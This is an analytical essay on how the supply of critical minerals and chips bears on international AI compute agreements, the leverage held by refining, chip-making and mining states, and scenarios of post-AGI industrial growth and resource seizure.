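Each new veto would also make the agreement slower to change, which is why Scher and colleagues want to keep the number small. It may be easier to offer such a state chips instead of a veto. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that accept international safeguards could import advanced chips. A country that mines or refines metals might join to get the chips, as any other country would.

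### Duplicate supply chains

Compute is easier to monitor when few plants make chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 fabrication plants. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while goods under nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

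Fear of holdup gives governments a reason to end this concentration. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and to build advanced chip plants on their own territory so they no longer depend on Taiwan. Each recommendation is reasonable alone, but if many countries built their own plants, inspectors would have more sites to cover, and a country could leave an agreement without losing its supply of chips.

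It is unclear how much duplication chip controls cause. Sastry and colleagues report a worry that American controls sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, but also the reply that China was working towards this long before the controls began in October 2022.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests how duplication could affect an agreement to pause AI development. In its model, a pause between two countries lasts only while each would have enough time to respond if the other secretly resumed. The follower starts six months behind. In the main example, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that flow shrinks as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The agreement requires a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months,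 so it would fail from the start unless monitoring became much cheaper. These figures come from assumed values, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

Duplicate refineries are much less of a problem for regulators than duplicate chip plants. A new gallium unit in Australia would not help anyone make chips outside the monitored plants, and it should make chip controls easier to keep by weakening the threat of retaliation. Duplicating later steps, such as lithography machines and advanced packaging, is more dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore treat equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the whole council's consent, because a country might join, build its own supply chain and then withdraw.

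Governments may also fail to build harmless duplicates, such as alternative sources of rare earths. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) reports that looser Chinese export controls could threaten billions of dollars of American public investment in rare-earth projects. A long truce could therefore leave the United States dependent on Chinese metals while China continued to build its own chip industry.

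### Can mutual dependence enforce an agreement?

Some people see this dependence as useful. A 2025 commentary in The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, presents the exchange of chips for rare earths as a restraint on conflict between the United States and China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, so each side has something to withhold. If either side broke an agreement on AI, the other could stop supplying it without sending inspectors, soldiers or hackers.

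Let G be what a government would gain by breaking the agreement, D the damage from the other side's cutoff, and q the chance that the other side finds out in time and responds. The government keeps the agreement if

q × D > G.

Suppose G is $100 billion and D is $300 billion. The government will keep its word if q is above one-third. If it has stored enough metal to halve the damage, q has to be above two-thirds. If the gain is lasting military superiority, which the government might value at far more than $300 billion, the threat of a cutoff won't be enough even with perfect monitoring.

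A cutoff of metals would also probably act too slowly to stop a government that could finish its secret project in six months, because chips already in use would keep running and chip plants have stocks. A cutoff can do harm quickly, as when the magnet shortage of 2025 closed car factories within weeks, but the harm falls on the rest of the economy while the project continues.

The threat also has to be available when a party considers breaking the agreement. China has already restricted metal exports in disputes over tariffs, territory and military blacklists. A buyer already cut off for one of those reasons has less to lose by breaking an AI agreement. Every refinery or chip plant that either side builds to avoid relying on the other also lowers D, so this kind of enforcement weakens over time.

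Mutual dependence should therefore help most with breaches that are visible, fairly small and likely to recur, such as a refused inspection or a late declaration of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests penalties such as losing access to chip-design software or to updates for a chip's built-in software. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use sabotage, rather than such penalties, to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. This could range from covert tampering with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Sabotage would work faster than an export ban, but it could start a war.

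### What proposals for limits on compute assume

Most proposals for international limits depend on the chip supply chain staying narrow.

| Proposal | Control over supply | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | License and track advanced chips | Dangerous AI still needs many specialised chips |
| Belfield | Sell chips only to countries that accept safeguards | Members make nearly all advanced chips |
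| Scher and colleagues | Monitor chips from fabrication; halt plants that inspectors can't monitor | No country can build a secret supply chain |
| Plan A | Track 98.5% of chips | Untraceable computing is at least ten years away |

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The figures in the table come from a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Tracking 98.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would still leave about 300,000 untracked, which is 30 times the number in the smallest data centre that satellites reliably find. By 2035 the same percentage would probably leave many more untracked.

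Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and none of the policies they list controls metals. The controls furthest up the supply chain are on chipmaking equipment, and only two proposals include them. Leaving out metals makes sense for monitoring, since tracking gallium would reveal little.

It is less sensible as a plan for keeping the agreement together. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted lets members keep making and using monitored chips, which is one of their main reasons to join. If China stopped exporting its metals over an unrelated dispute, that benefit would shrink for every member that had kept the rules. Members could reduce this risk by promising to supply monitored chip plants during trade disputes, or by holding a shared stock of metals for them. No court could enforce the promise, or the rest of the agreement, but a stock already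 stored outside China would be harder to take back.

### Would a shortage slow AI development?

A material shortage would probably slow AI less than most other industries, because AI companies can outbid almost anyone for scarce materials, as chipmakers did for helium. Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Per company, that is about nine times what Alibaba, one of China's largest AI firms, plans to spend in an average year.

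A moderate shortage would also take time to have much effect. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, so a stock of 100 grows to 400 in a year. If a shortage cut the year's new chips by a fifth, the stock would reach 340, about six weeks behind. In the same model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research at the end of the year would be about 8% slower than planned. A complete halt in new chips for a year would set back the growth of compute by at least a year, but nothing on that scale has happened yet.

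Regulators also could not choose whom the delay affected. If China cut off metals, chip plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would run short first, and American AI companies buy many of the chips these plants make. Chinese developers have the metals but lack advanced chips, and Anthropic, which competes with them, argues that a lack of compute keeps them from catching up. A metal shortage would therefore tend to narrow the American lead. It might also slow Chinese developers a little, if Gan is right that a follower depends heavily on the leader's ideas.

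Among American companies, a shortage would affect the richest last, although they train the largest models and are the ones a safety regulator would most want to slow. Universities, small developers and robot makers would lose their supplies earlier. A secret project that already had its chips would hardly be affected. The shortage could also slow safety research, which needs the same chips as other AI research.

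A smaller supply of chips could make an agreed pause last longer. In Gan's main example, the two countries keep installing chips during the pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months over two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after about 19 months, far short of the five years in Plan A. Scher and colleagues would let their council cap annual chip production for a similar reason, and inspectors could enforce a cap at the chip plants without waiting for a shortage.

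## Which states gain leverage, and would it last as AI advances?

A cap on chip production would need the consent of governments that depend on one another to very different degrees. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this imbalance in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarizes his argument that both sides gain from trade, but rarely equally, and the side that would lose less if trade stopped has power over the other. Hirschman also invented the concentration index that Akimitsu applies to minerals, and he meant it to measure the power of nations, not firms.

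According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Hirschman thought a country's dependence on a trading partner was determined by how well it could replace that partner as a buyer and as a seller. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and China refines most of it, so each would struggle to replace the other. But cobalt is one of Congo's main exports and a tiny part of China's economy, so Congo probably depends more on China than China does on Congo.

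In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Networks tend to develop hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub, and suitable laws and agencies at home, can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its allies can do both with the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States can collect information but lacks the domestic institutions to cut other states off. Likewise, a government that struggles to police its small-scale mines, as Congo's may, can make less use of the hub on its territory.

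*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) objects that Farrell and Newman leave out politics inside the target country. The objection seems right for the magnet dispute, where carmakers' warnings and Nvidia's lobbying may have affected what Washington was willing to give up.

### Why the last tenth of a market matters most

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns these ideas into a formal model. A dominant country, which the model calls a hegemon, tells foreign companies to do something costly or lose access to its inputs. The most it can demand is

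value to the company with the hegemon's inputs − value without them.

The hegemon can widen this gap by making its own inputs more attractive, for example with subsidies, or by making the alternatives worse. Other governments try to narrow it by supporting alternatives at home, as the United States does with its price floor for rare earths.

Power in this model rises much faster than market share. Clayton and colleagues write that a target has almost no way out when the hegemon controls 95% of an input, but has real options when it controls 85%. A simplified calculation with the same general type of production function shows why. If a supplier with market share s cuts a buyer off and all other suppliers keep their prices, the cost of an equally useful amount of the input is multiplied by

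(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (ε − 1)),

where ε measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. The table assumes that ε is 3 for every input, so that only market share differs.

| Supplier | Share of world supply | Cost multiple after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, copper mining | 23% | 1.1 |
| Qatar, helium | 33% | 1.2 |
| Congo, cobalt mining | 75% | 2.0 |
| China, cobalt refining | 79% | 2.2 |
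| China, rare-earth refining | 90% | 3.2 |
| China, graphite processing | 93% | 3.8 |
| China, gallium | 99% | 10 |

If new recovery units outside China cut its share of gallium to 90%, the multiple would fall from 10 to 3.2, even though China would still dominate the market. The true multiples for the concentrated metals are probably higher, because the remaining suppliers could not sell unlimited amounts at the old price.

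Clayton and colleagues conclude that a country can gain a lot of security by diversifying a few inputs, without giving up most trade. They give the example of Russia, which built alternative payment systems after 2014 and suffered less than many expected from the financial sanctions of 2022. But they also find that governments acting separately diversify too much, because each ignores how its withdrawal makes the shared system less useful to everyone else. A hegemon can therefore gain by credibly limiting its demands. China's suspension of its harshest export rules is unlikely to be credible enough to persuade anyone to cancel a planned refinery, because China renews it for only two months at a time.

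The most effective threats are the hardest to count, because a target that gives in is never cut off. Clayton and colleagues used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of such pressure. Western companies mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese companies responded to the chip controls by spending more on research.

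### Ranking the states

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula for deciding which goods deserve a government's attention:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization.

Importance is a good's economic or military usefulness. The externality is an effect that companies ignore, such as the harm a cutoff would do to the country when each company buys from the cheapest seller. Nationalization here means how far the effect helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, not the seizure of property. Because the three are multiplied, a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Wheat is important, but so many countries sell it that no one needs to fear a cutoff, and the same is nearly true of copper.

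Ding and Dafoe distinguish goods that are vulnerable to cutoffs from goods, such as aircraft engines, whose producers benefit from long experience, large scale or an early start. Advanced chips fit both categories. Refined metals fit mainly the first, although Chinese refiners also have two decades of experience. An ore that other countries can also mine gives its owner neither advantage.

The ranking below is a judgement of how much leverage each group has over the AI and robot industries for the next several years.

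| Rank | Group | Source of leverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip-producing states: United States, Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea | Machines and skills that take many years to copy | Several governments have to agree |
| 2 | Refiners, chiefly China | Near-monopolies in several metals, cheap to withhold | Others can build refineries within years |
| 3 | Large buyers: United States, European Union, Japan, and China for ores | Can offer or refuse markets, loans and military protection | They need the inputs |
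| 4 | Mining states: Congo, Chile, Peru and others | Control over foreign-owned mines | One or two minerals each, with other sellers or substitutes |

Ranking chip-producing states above China is debatable. China's magnet licences closed foreign car factories within weeks, while limits on chips hold back Chinese AI over years. Chip-producing states come first here because their position should last longer and the United States can combine chips with other threats. Clayton and colleagues argue that a country has more power when it can withdraw several things at once. By their estimates, financial services are an important source of American power, and almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. Congo can withhold cobalt and some copper, but it has no bank network or chip industry to add to the threat.

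These ranks describe groups, so a particular buyer may be safer than its group's rank suggests. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) argues more generally that dependence and risk do not always go together in a network of suppliers. Taiwan's chipmakers, for example, kept working after they lost their main source of helium.

### Could mining states act together?

Chile, Congo and Peru together mine 49% of the world's copper. If they acted as one supplier, the cost multiple in the calculation above would be 1.4, compared with 1.1 for Chile alone.

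Copper exporters have tried restricting supply before. In 1967 Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia founded a council of copper-exporting countries, known by its French initials as CIPEC. After the copper price fell by more than half in 1974, they agreed to cut exports by 10%, and later by 15%. The price stayed low because a recession had reduced demand and buyers could turn to scrap, existing stocks and mines in other countries. The members also needed the foreign currency from exports, and Chile, with some of the cheapest copper to mine, increasingly preferred to expand production.

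Bauxite producers did better at first. Seven countries, including Australia, Guinea and Jamaica, founded the International Bauxite Association in 1974. The same year Jamaica introduced a levy linked to the price of aluminium, which raised its bauxite revenue several-fold, and other Caribbean producers followed. The companies could not switch quickly because they had built refineries to suit particular ores, and bauxite made up only a small part of the cost of aluminium. The producers' leverage came mainly from holdup of investors, and it faded as the companies made new investments elsewhere. Australia, the largest producer, did not copy the levy, and Brazil opened large mines outside the association. By the mid-1980s Jamaica was mining less than half as much bauxite as in 1974. Both producer groups had dissolved by the mid-1990s.

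It is hard for a group with half the market to gain from cutting exports. If buyers use 0.5% less for each 1% rise in price, a 10% cut in the group's exports reduces world supply by 5% and raises the price by 10%, so the group earns 1% less. If outside producers respond by selling 5% more, the price rises by only 5% and the group loses 5.5% of its revenue. A member that secretly ignores the cut does much better, because it sells its full output at the higher price. Cutting exports pays more when the group has a larger share, when buyers have fewer substitutes, or when mining less also saves a lot of money.

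Recent proposals for producer groups have not got as far as CIPEC. In 2022 Indonesia suggested a nickel group modelled on OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, and Argentina, Bolivia and Chile have discussed one for lithium. Neither idea had produced shared quotas by 2025. Cobalt looks more promising, because a group would need only Congo and Indonesia. But Indonesia's cobalt is mined with its nickel, so to limit cobalt supply it would have to cut nickel production too or pay to store the cobalt. It currently benefits from Congo's restrictions without sacrificing anything, much as Australia benefited from Jamaica's levy.

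### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

All of this assumes that the economy grows at roughly today's pace. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, considers what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do. The essay assumes that robots would also automate physical work, and suggests that the leading country might then come to produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

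Today, a country that starts twice as large as another and grows at the same rate stays twice as large. With AGI, output could pay for more machine labour, which would produce more output, so a larger economy might also grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.05 a year. After nine years their outputs are 20 and 1.8, so a twofold lead has become an elevenfold one.

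The equation assumes that countries don't trade. If the other countries traded with one another, they would grow as one economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

The essay also considers what happens if trade stops, which is the threat behind holdup. No country can make everything it needs, and rebuilding the chip supply chain alone would be very expensive. But if a leading country with more than half of world output stopped trading, and output everywhere fell by two-thirds, it would still have more than half. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its original level in about 19 months. Because the leader could survive without trade, it could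 insist on better terms for continuing it. The weak point is the assumption that every country's output would fall by the same proportion, since a leader without magnets could lose far more than the country that had refused to sell them.

Forethought's main reason to doubt its own argument is that technology would spread. AI labour would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the leading country. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad, and other countries would build most of the new robots. The owners of the physical inputs might then keep most of the gains, though an AI company without rivals could take most of them instead. A mining state's gains might therefore depend as much on competition between AI suppliers as on the quality of its ore.

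One participant in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is more pessimistic about the prospects of mining states, arguing that a country a few months ahead in AI could sell software, drugs and other new products and spend the income on minerals. Sellers of raw materials would struggle to combine against such a buyer, because none of them has a monopoly like ASML's. Even an embargo might fail, depending on how much material the leading country needed to start a self-sustaining robot economy.

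Forethought's podcast discussion *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. China would be the obvious candidate, given its refineries and magnet factories.

### How much would raw materials slow growth?

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that robots controlled by advanced AI could at first double in number about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The paper reaches the one-year estimate in two ways. First, American factories produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so if they made only more factories, they could double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that time. Second, a $100,000 humanoid robot working day and night could earn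 $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months, but new factories take time and money to build, which raises the estimate to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar think later doublings could take days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, but they present all these estimates as rough.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure, finding that output could double roughly every year. Binder uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries needed to build more machines could expand together if they reinvested everything. Binder also finds that costlier minerals would hardly slow this growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is the one resource that would run short.

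*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical study behind the article, tests what happens if mines need much more equipment per tonne produced. The table shows the study's growth rates as doubling times for factories that run around the clock.

| Equipment needed per tonne | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores | Oil and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10.6 months | 10.6 months | 10.6 months |
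| 5 times as much | 10.7 months | 11.1 months | 14.3 months |
| 20 times as much | 11.1 months | 12.9 months | 35.7 months |

These results support the view that geology will not stop fast growth, but they are much weaker evidence about holdup. The study models an economy with no foreign trade, so no foreign supplier could cut it off. It also treats scarcity as a higher cost, whereas the main danger with minor metals is a cutoff in supply.

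In response to worries about resources, Davidson and Hadshar argue that past shortages never capped growth, because people used less, found substitutes or improved mining. This is a good reason to doubt a permanent limit, but it is weaker evidence against a delay of a few years, which could be long enough for a supplier to demand a great deal.

### Could cheap labour make minerals more valuable?

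If machines can do almost any work, labour becomes cheap and whatever machines cannot quickly make more of becomes relatively scarce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a $30,000 robot could replace about $260,000 worth of human labour a year. If that robot needed 120 grams of dysprosium and could not work without it, a buyer could pay almost $230,000 for the dysprosium, or about $1.9 million a kilogram, and still break even in the first year.

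The price would stay far below that for two reasons. If a robot with larger, weaker magnets cost an extra $5,000, no one would pay more than about $42,000 a kilogram for dysprosium. The value of robots' work would also fall as they multiplied. Once robot labour sold for $1 an hour, a robot would earn less than $9,000 a year, and a buyer could pay much less for any of its parts. The owner of a scarce metal should therefore have the most power early in the boom, when robots are few and their work is still priced against human wages.

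The time needed to open a mine also favours existing owners. If a mine takes four to five years to open, an economy that doubled every year would be 16 to 32 times as large by then. Growth would start more slowly, since Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, and robots might also build mines faster. But for those first few years, existing mines and refineries would be very hard to replace.

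Recycling would hardly help. If robot production doubled every year instead of growing by 20%, the share of magnets that old robots could supply would fall from 16% to about 0.1%. Recycling couldn't supply much of the copper needed for growth either, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as people have ever mined.

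Substitution is a more serious threat to mineral owners. Chile was the world's main supplier of nitrates when the First World War began. Ding and Dafoe describe how the British blockade cut Germany off from them and disrupted its production of explosives. Germany then made nitrates from the nitrogen in air, and Chile's industry declined steeply after the war. Aluminium could replace copper in motors as well as overhead lines. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which most factories could accept. The extra size and weight might be a problem in robot arms.

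New deposits could also weaken mineral owners. Ding and Dafoe note that governments once worried about securing uranium, which turned out to be plentiful in many countries. The best candidate now is the Pacific seabed, where one zone holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel and 50 million of cobalt in loose nodules, compared with land reserves of 130 million and 11 million. Nobody had mined these nodules commercially by 2025, mainly because the International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules. The deposits lie outside any state's territory, so a company mining them would have no host state to fear in the usual sense. Dependence on dysprosium suppliers is harder to escape, because new producers may have to mine and process 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths. But robots would earn so much that even this might be worth paying for.

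AI could also give a host state less reason to keep its agreement with a foreign mining company. A government that could hire AI engineers and buy robot miners could run a seized mine better than Niger can now (a higher e in the seizure condition). However, if those robots depended on a foreign AI supplier, the supplier could switch them off. Binder also worries that a government that gets its income from machines instead of taxpayers can more easily ignore its citizens, as some oil states already do.

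### Would states seize minerals instead of buying them?

Some people argue that AGI would make conquest more attractive than trade. At present, most of a country's economic value comes from its people, and an invader can't easily make them work well. A powerful state therefore does better by trading with a weak one. If AI made human labour cheap, most of the value would lie in land, minerals and machines, which are much easier to take. An invader could bring its own robots to work the mines.

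Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mineral region will yield a surplus of $300 billion, that a foreign buyer gets half of it through trade, and that an invasion would cost the buyer $80 billion. If the invader needed unwilling local miners and could keep only 60% of the surplus, it would gain $30 billion more than through trade, which is less than the cost of the war. With robots it might keep 95% and gain $135 billion more than through trade, so the invasion would pay. If the region's surplus were only $100 billion, invading would not pay even with robots. The argument therefore depends on the minerals staying valuable as well as on labour becoming cheap, and substitutes could make the minerals less valuable.

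Critics reply that war destroys value, so intelligent parties should prefer a deal. In the example, the invader ends up with $205 billion, or 68% of the surplus. A deal that gave it 70% would be better for both sides, and the owner would keep $90 billion instead of nothing. On this view, military superiority would mostly mean worse terms for the mining state. But the owner also has to believe the stronger state won't return for more, and that becomes harder if the gap between them keeps growing. Binder calculates that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the output, including weapons.

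States have used both seizure and pressure to gain access to other countries' resources. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and took its oilfields, but a coalition expelled it within seven months. After Iran nationalized its oil, the United States and Britain backed a coup in 1953, and a new agreement the next year brought Western companies back. Clayton and colleagues cite research finding that countries where the CIA intervened during the Cold War went on to import more from the United States. In April 2025, Ukraine agreed to share income from new mineral projects with the United States, weeks after Washington briefly suspended military aid. In most of these cases, the stronger state wanted access or better terms and left the territory under local rule.

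Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that economic size will lead to conquest. A participant in the discussion of Forethought's essay points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Forethought's side replies that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' weapons. This possibility is very speculative, and it matters mainly for a state such as China, which has both refineries and a nuclear arsenal. Congo, Chile and Indonesia have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to rely for protection on allies, on rival buyers who don't want one power to control the mines, or on other deposits that make an invasion unnecessary.
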